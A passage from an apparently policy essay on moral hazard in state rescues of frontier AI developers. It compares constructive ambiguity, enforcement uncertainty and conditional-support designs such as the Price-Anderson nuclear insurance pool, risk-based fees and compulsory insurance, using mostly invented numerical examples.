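Small firms have the strongest reason to copy. A large bank gains from being different because it can buy a small bank that fails, but a small bank can't buy a large one and is more likely to get help if both fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study which found that US regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. Managers also copy one another to protect their reputations, so the pattern does not prove that the regional banks were counting on a rescue.

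AI developers already share many risks without planning to. They depend on the same few chipmakers and are counting on the same growth in demand, so a crash could ruin several of them at once. They may also use similar training methods and tests, in which case one flaw could cause accidents at several companies. If a smaller developer expected the state to rescue it along with the others, it would have one less reason to try a different approach to safety.

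### Does having several developers make a denial believable?

Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, are more hopeful, because firms rarely all fail at once. When the first firm gets into trouble, the government may not know whether the problem is isolated, so it has a reason to wait and learn more, even if that means letting that firm fail. Each firm therefore tries to be a little safer than the others to avoid being the first in trouble.

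The government is itself uncertain, so it doesn't need to feign uncertainty. Officials had only sparse figures when they rescued Continental Illinois, and Nosal and Ordoñez think similar doubts partly explain why officials let Lehman Brothers fail. In their basic model, banks compete to avoid failing first, which makes them as careful as they would be if they fully believed a promise of no bailouts. When luck also affects which bank fails first, banks are less careful than that, but more careful than if they were sure of a rescue.

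Having more firms strengthens the effect, because a healthy buyer is more likely to exist and the government learns more by waiting. One very large firm weakens it, because that firm expects a rescue even if it fails first and so takes more risk. The smaller firms then need only be slightly safer than it is.

This supports the argument David Sacks made in 2025 that the United States could let one frontier developer fail because it had at least four others. The argument is strongest when a developer fails alone, especially after an accident it caused, and its rivals are healthy enough to take over its staff and computers. But a buyer would need to afford the purchase. Anthropic held $131 billion in October 2026, but it had promised to pay nearly seven times as much for computing power and other things. Competition authorities might also object if one leading developer bought another.

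The argument is much weaker in a general crash, when every possible buyer is in trouble. If Leicht is right to doubt that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, OpenAI is like the very large bank in Nosal and Ordoñez's model, and its size may give its rivals some protection.

Even where this competition works, it may not improve safety testing. The banks in the model avoid failing first by borrowing less and keeping more cash, but an AI developer could keep more cash by cutting its safety budget. The developer would have a reason to test more carefully only if it feared that the first company to cause a disaster would be the one left to fail.

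### Silence or a flat denial

The effect of ambiguity depends on what firms would otherwise believe. The developer that accepts a 0.5 percent chance of disaster when it is sure of a full rescue accepts 0.26 percent if official silence leaves it thinking a rescue is only 40 percent likely. If a firm denial would have lowered that estimate to 10 percent, the developer would have accepted 0.21 percent, so silence makes it less careful than the denial would.

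Central banks usually deal with the first kind of firm, but OpenAI in late 2025 was probably closer to the second. No law promised it a rescue, and no government had yet saved a frontier developer. The White House's denial that November removed an ambiguity that, as Leicht observed, had been useful to OpenAI.

However, a denial is easy to make. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted officials who spoke anonymously and said the government had no plans for a backstop. Such a statement doesn't bind the people who made it, let alone the next administration. It still makes a bailout more embarrassing, and public pledges by members of Congress would make it harder to change course. I therefore think the government should deny plans to rescue AI developers rather than stay silent, even though neither would settle whether it rescues them in a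 crisis.

A government could strengthen its denial in the two ways Lacker describes, by accepting legal limits on its powers or by building a reputation for keeping its word. Legal limits can still leave room for support. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 stopped the Fed from making emergency loans to individual firms outside broad lending programmes, but it also gave officials new discretion to intervene when a large financial firm fails. In 2023 regulators still guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank.

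### When enforcement is uncertain

A threat to enforce safety rules can also be time-inconsistent. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* notes that penalties have downsides for the regulator as well as the bank. Suspending a widely used AI model would disrupt its customers, and officials might relent when hospitals and businesses complained. If five developers all skipped the same required test, enforcement might mean suspending five models at once, which would be even harder. Developers can therefore gain from breaking a rule together, much as banks can gain from failing together.

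Keeping developers unsure about enforcement could deter those that expect leniency. In the earlier example of a fixed testing rule, a developer complied if it put the chance of enforcement above 32 percent. If doubt raised its estimate from 10 to 40 percent, it would start running the tests. But the same policy could lead a developer that had expected strict enforcement to skip the tests, for example if doubt lowered its estimate from 80 to 25 percent.

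Uncertainty about what a rule requires is more harmful, because developers can be penalized even when they are careful. In the same example, compliance costs the developer $640 million after allowing for the accidents it prevents, and the penalty is a delay that costs $2 billion. Suppose the developer faces a 50 percent chance of that delay if it skips the tests. Under a clear rule, running the tests eliminates that risk, which saves the developer $1 billion on average, so it complies. Under a vague rule, it might still face a 30 percent chance of delay after running every test it could think of. The tests would then save it only $400 million on average, so it would skip them.

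The US system for reviewing advanced models had this weakness in 2026 because officials would not disclose how it worked. A regulator could instead follow the example of tax authorities, publishing exactly what developers must do and keeping only the timing of inspections secret. Developers could then be sure how to comply, but not whether anyone would notice if they didn't.

### When ambiguity would raise care

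Constructive ambiguity could make developers more careful if they would otherwise be confident of a rescue and the government is prepared to let some of them fail. Those conditions are most plausible when several developers of similar size are competing and only one is in trouble. If one developer is too important to lose, or if all of them would fail together, developers and their lenders can infer that the government will step in even if it never says so.

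Developers will learn which case they are in only when one of them fails. Goodfriend and Lacker compare a reputation for refusing rescues to the Fed's reputation for low inflation, which took almost twenty years and several painful attempts to build. A government could start building its reputation much less painfully by letting a developer go through an ordinary commercial bankruptcy. That would make its denials more believable in the next bankruptcy, but developers would learn less from it about what the government would do after a disaster, when the pressure to help would be far greater.

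## Putting prices and conditions on state support

A developer that expects state help after a disaster, whatever officials say beforehand, has free insurance. If a government cannot withdraw this insurance, it could still charge for it or offer it only to companies that take care. Such **conditional support** reduces moral hazard only if careful developers pay less or receive more support than careless ones. The main designs differ in who pays and when.

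| Design | Who pays | When | What lowers a developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency loan at a penalty rate | The developer | During and after a crisis | Keeping enough cash to avoid borrowing |
| Losses for owners and creditors first | Shareholders, then lenders and suppliers | When the company fails | Avoiding failure |
| Industry pool, as in nuclear power | Every company in the industry | After an accident | Fewer accidents anywhere |
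| Fee for state cover | Each developer | Before any accident | A lower estimated risk |
| Shared liability | The failed developer's rivals | After it runs out of money | A lower score on a risk formula |
| Compulsory private insurance | Each developer | Before any accident | Satisfying the insurer |
| Liability protection | Victims, or the state if it compensates them | After a disaster | Meeting a safety standard |
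| State shareholding | Existing shareholders | When the state gets its shares | Nothing related to safety |

### Tools from banking

Bagehot wanted central banks to lend freely in a panic, but at a high interest rate and only against good security. Suppose a crash leaves a sound developer short of cash, and it borrows $20 billion from the state for a year at 12 percent when it would normally pay 7 percent (the figures in this section's examples are invented). The loan costs an extra $1 billion, so the developer has a reason to keep larger reserves. But the size of that penalty depends on how much cash the developer needs, not on how well it tested its models. If the developer faced enormous claims after a disaster, an expensive loan would only bring it closer to bankruptcy.

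AI developers also have less reliable collateral to offer than banks do. A bank can pledge loans that another bank could collect. A lender that seized a developer's best model might find within months that a rival had built a better one or that a thief had copied it. Staff can leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023. Contracts for computing power are assets, but they also commit the developer to payments.

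Making owners bear losses first is better suited to AI developers, since they raise much of their money by selling shares. The state can cancel a company's shares while keeping its services running, so the owners gain nothing from a rescue. Imposing losses on creditors is harder, because the largest may be the cloud companies whose computers run the models. They could stop supplying the developer if the state cancelled its debts to them.

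Large US banks must also write **living wills**, which are plans for closing them down in an orderly way. A developer's plan could name who would take over its models, protect them from theft and watch for misuse. It could also set aside money to keep security staff and to serve hospitals until they found another supplier. The plan would make the state's threat to let the company fail more believable, though it would not directly reward testing. It would be little use if the staff left at once or if every possible buyer was also in trouble.

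### How an industry pool replaced state indemnity

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 first insured nuclear operators with public money and later made them insure one another. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explain that fear of enormous claims was keeping private companies out of nuclear power. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. Congress required reactor owners to carry that much insurance, added a government indemnity of $500 million and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

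From 1965 the government's share fell by a dollar for every dollar that private insurers added. In 1975 Congress created a second layer, under which the owner of each large reactor would pay up to $5 million after a serious accident at any of them. When the eightieth large reactor got its licence in November 1982, this layer reached $400 million. By then private insurance had grown to $160 million, so the two layers covered the full $560 million and the government's share disappeared.

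The amounts are now much larger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of 95 reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $166 million with a surcharge. The two layers total about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

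These charges do little to reward care. If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, the site's insurer would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay $100 million for each of the 95 reactors in the pool. The charge would be the same for the damaged reactor as for the safest one. Insurers do adjust premiums for the first layer after inspecting plants, as Trout notes. But the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site in 2025, so even a perfect inspection could not save an owner much.

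The old government indemnity was no better at encouraging precaution. Its fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so Trout concludes that the only precaution it could have encouraged was building a smaller plant. Reactor owners had other reasons to be careful, including inspections by regulators and their own industry. An accident could also ruin their plant. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, far more than the $71 million that insurers paid in claims and legal costs.

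The public still insures the largest accidents and charges nothing for it. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' own projections of the worst accidents, which put the economic damage outside the plant at $6 billion to $57 billion. The Fukushima accident in Japan cost more than $200 billion. Since 1975 the law has committed Congress to take whatever action it thinks necessary if damage exceeds the cap, but the law does not specify where the money would come from.

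CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI. It cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with the government behind both. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion nuclear pool. The richest could afford that, but the pool might fail if one company's disaster led governments to shut down the others.

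One part of Price-Anderson relies on penalties instead of prices. The Department of Energy fully indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear sites, currently up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules. Their directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. A government could offer AI developers the same arrangement, but developers that expected the government to waive the penalties would in effect have free insurance.

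### Charging for the danger in advance

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, any developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee before each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, then survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each disaster was for a model of a given size. The survey might take place once a year, and the results would set the fees until the next one.

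Developers have a reason to understate the danger, and independent experts may not think hard about it. Trout would therefore pay respondents through the **Bayesian Truth Serum**, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the experts are asked whether a disaster is more or less likely than 1 in 1,000. They predict on average that 20 percent will choose "more likely", but 30 percent do. Each expert who chose "more likely" scores ln(30/20), or about +0.41. The other 70 percent each score ln(70/80), or about −0.13, because their answer was less common than predicted. The experts also score points for accurate predictions.

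The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect more people to share that belief than the average respondent expects. If she also thinks most other people will be honest, she will expect her honest answer to be surprisingly common and to pay best.

A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from a good score, so Trout suggests either making the rewards much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

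A fee based on risk gives a developer a financial reason to become safer. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a covered loss of $100 billion. The probability is invented, but the loss is roughly the direct damage in an insurance industry scenario of a severe AI event, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $50 million a year, so it would be willing to spend $30 million a year on tests that achieved this. If the fee were fixed at $100 million, reducing the risk would not lower it.

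A fee paid in advance also works when nobody could pay for the harm afterwards. The developer in the earlier example had $500 billion to lose but could cause $5 trillion of harm. The government could charge it the expected cost of the other $4.5 trillion. The developer would then reduce the chance of disaster from 0.2 percent to the ideal 0.02 percent, because each further cut in risk would also cut its fee. At that level the fee would be $900 million, which the developer could afford. A fee could work even for the risk of human extinction, since the developer would pay it while everyone is still alive.

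Trout recommends that the fee depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. If it depended on nothing else, two developers with equally large models would pay the same even if one had much better safeguards. Trout objects to the nuclear fees for the same reason. To avoid this problem, the experts surveyed would also have to assess each developer's safeguards, and they would need enough access to do so.

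Trout proposes spending the fees on safety research instead of saving them for victims. Developers would choose research projects to support, and the government would add more to those with many backers. Under the formula, known as quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This encourages developers to fund research that rivals can copy, because their contributions can attract public money. A company could cheat by posing as several contributors.

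### Making rivals or insurers pay

Under Friedman's plan, other developers would pay what a bankrupt developer could not, without using public money. The responsible company would normally have to use up its own money first, so it would have as much to lose as before. Friedman also considers letting the others pay sooner, perhaps as a loan, if the company's survival would help safety.

The main benefit would be that developers would watch one another. Suppose five developers are each worth $500 billion, and one has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Such harm would cost each of its four rivals its full value, so each rival faces an expected loss of $1 billion. Spending another $690 million on safety would halve the chance of harm and reduce the rivals' combined expected loss by $2 billion, so they would gain by insisting on the work or even paying for it. Friedman suggests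 exempting such safety agreements from competition law.

Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. These mostly measure size, so a developer could not lower its share by testing more thoroughly unless the formula also included audited safeguards. The plan is weakest after the largest disasters. In the example, the five developers have only $2.5 trillion in total, so victims would recover at most half their losses and the whole industry would be bankrupt. A government that might have let one developer fail would then have a strong reason to rescue all of them.

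In a 2025 study, Trout prefers compulsory insurance. Only the few leading developers would need it, and only for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the use of AI to make a biological weapon. They would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer. They could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would not be independent. Trout thinks a broader requirement with a limit of about $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would compete for customers and wait to see what went wrong.

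Insurers might refuse to sell so much cover. Trout's conversations with them suggested that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, and that there would be too few willing insurers for cover much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threatening to make existing insurers provide the cover if developers do not. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests a developers' mutual for catastrophic risks, possibly alongside a government backstop.

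At a premium of 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A discount on that would hardly influence a developer that spends billions on precautions, and a company as rich as Anthropic could pay a $2 billion claim from its own cash. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover and so stop a careless developer from operating. Insurance also creates some moral hazard, though with a limit this low the developer would still bear most of the cost of a large disaster.

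Insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) describes cases in which lawyers provided by cyber insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout therefore recommends holding developers liable for catastrophes even if no one can prove they were at fault.

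### Offering legal protection or taking shares

A state could also protect developers from lawsuits if they met a safety standard, as the Illinois bill SB 3444 proposed in a weak form. CSIS cites the SAFETY Act of 2002 as an existing law of this kind. It gives some liability protection to anti-terrorism technology that passes a government review.

Offering a developer protection in return for meeting a safety standard is a weak incentive when disasters are rare. In an earlier example, a safety rule that lowered the chance of disaster to 0.05 percent left a developer $640 million worse off. If complying also spared it $200 billion of costs after a disaster, that protection would be worth only 0.05 percent of $200 billion, or $100 million, so the developer would still refuse. It would volunteer only for a standard close to what it already did, and the protection would then weaken its reasons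 to take precautions the standard didn't require. A mandatory standard without the protection would avoid both problems.

The state can make a rescue less attractive to a company's owners by taking shares in the company, as Acharya and Yorulmazer propose for banks. Suppose a developer's value falls from $300 billion to $20 billion in a crisis, and the state invests $40 billion in return for two-thirds of the shares. If the company recovers fully, the original owners' shares are worth $100 billion instead of $300 billion. In the model, a developer would accept a 0.5 percent chance of disaster if it expected a full rescue with no loss of ownership, but 0.25 percent if it expected this dilution.

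Shares that the government takes in ordinary times, like the 5 percent that OpenAI offered, give the public part of the industry's gains but don't charge companies for the risks they create, because a careless company gives up the same share as a careful one. Owning shares also gives the government a reason to regulate leniently. Holding them in a separate fund with no influence over regulators would weaken that reason but not remove it, because the treasury would still gain.

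### Can anyone price these risks?

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a fee. Trout, who now works for an AI insurance start-up, replies that nuclear insurers once had very little data either. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report put the figure at one in 20,000. He adds that developers can test AI systems for weaknesses much more cheaply than anyone can test a reactor.

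Insurers' wider record is less reassuring. Trout's 2025 study finds that insurers price uncertain risks fairly well if they have thought about them, but can suffer ruinous losses from risks they never considered. The September 11 attacks and the long Covid closures both surprised them. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests borrowing an exercise from the US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined attacks, such as a bomb that destroys much of a port.

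A fee can improve incentives even if the risk estimates behind it are badly wrong. If experts put every risk at a tenth of its true size, the developer in the economic model would accept a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, which is five times the ideal but half of what it would accept without a fee. If experts overestimated the risk tenfold, the developer would spend $7.7 billion on care instead of the ideal $5.5 billion. Even a fee based only on an AI model's size could prevent some harmful projects. The developer in the earlier example, which trained a model worth $5 billion at a cost to society of at least $6.5 billion, would have dropped the project if a flat fee had added more than $800 million to its costs.

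Formal cover with a flat fee can still be worse than none, because it replaces a vague hope of help with a promise. A developer that expects the state to cover a tenth of its loss accepts a 0.22 percent chance of disaster. If it pays a flat fee and the state promises to cover half, it accepts a 0.4 percent chance. Developers had little reason by December 2026 to expect a rescue after a disaster they had caused, so a government could easily create more protection than it charged for. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better data on losses before authorising it.

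### Who would set the terms, and who would keep to them

Developers would have good reason to influence any scheme, and they employ many of the people who understand the risks. A mutual they controlled might set lax standards. They would also have reason to lobby over any formula, because a small change can be worth a lot of money. Under a rule Congress added to Price-Anderson in 2005, six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant count as a single reactor, so their operator would owe the pool $166 million after an accident elsewhere, compared with $996 million for six large reactors.

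Insurers might also lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced them. This is somewhat reassuring, but frontier developers have much closer ties to the government than most insurance customers do.

A government may not enforce even well-designed terms in a crisis. Friedman's plan would require it to collect enormous sums from the surviving developers when it most feared losing the industry, so officials would be tempted to waive the payments. Wiping out a failed developer's shareholders is easier, as the rescue of Continental Illinois showed.

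Vague terms for state support would make the problem worse. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses until they settled in 2024. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and which official decides. A developer could then predict when it would get help, though it might also learn how to qualify for it.

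Officials cannot waive a fee after a disaster if the developer has already paid it. They could still fail to collect it beforehand, for example because they feared it would slow American companies in a race with China. Unlike most forbearance, though, the missing money would at least show in the public accounts.
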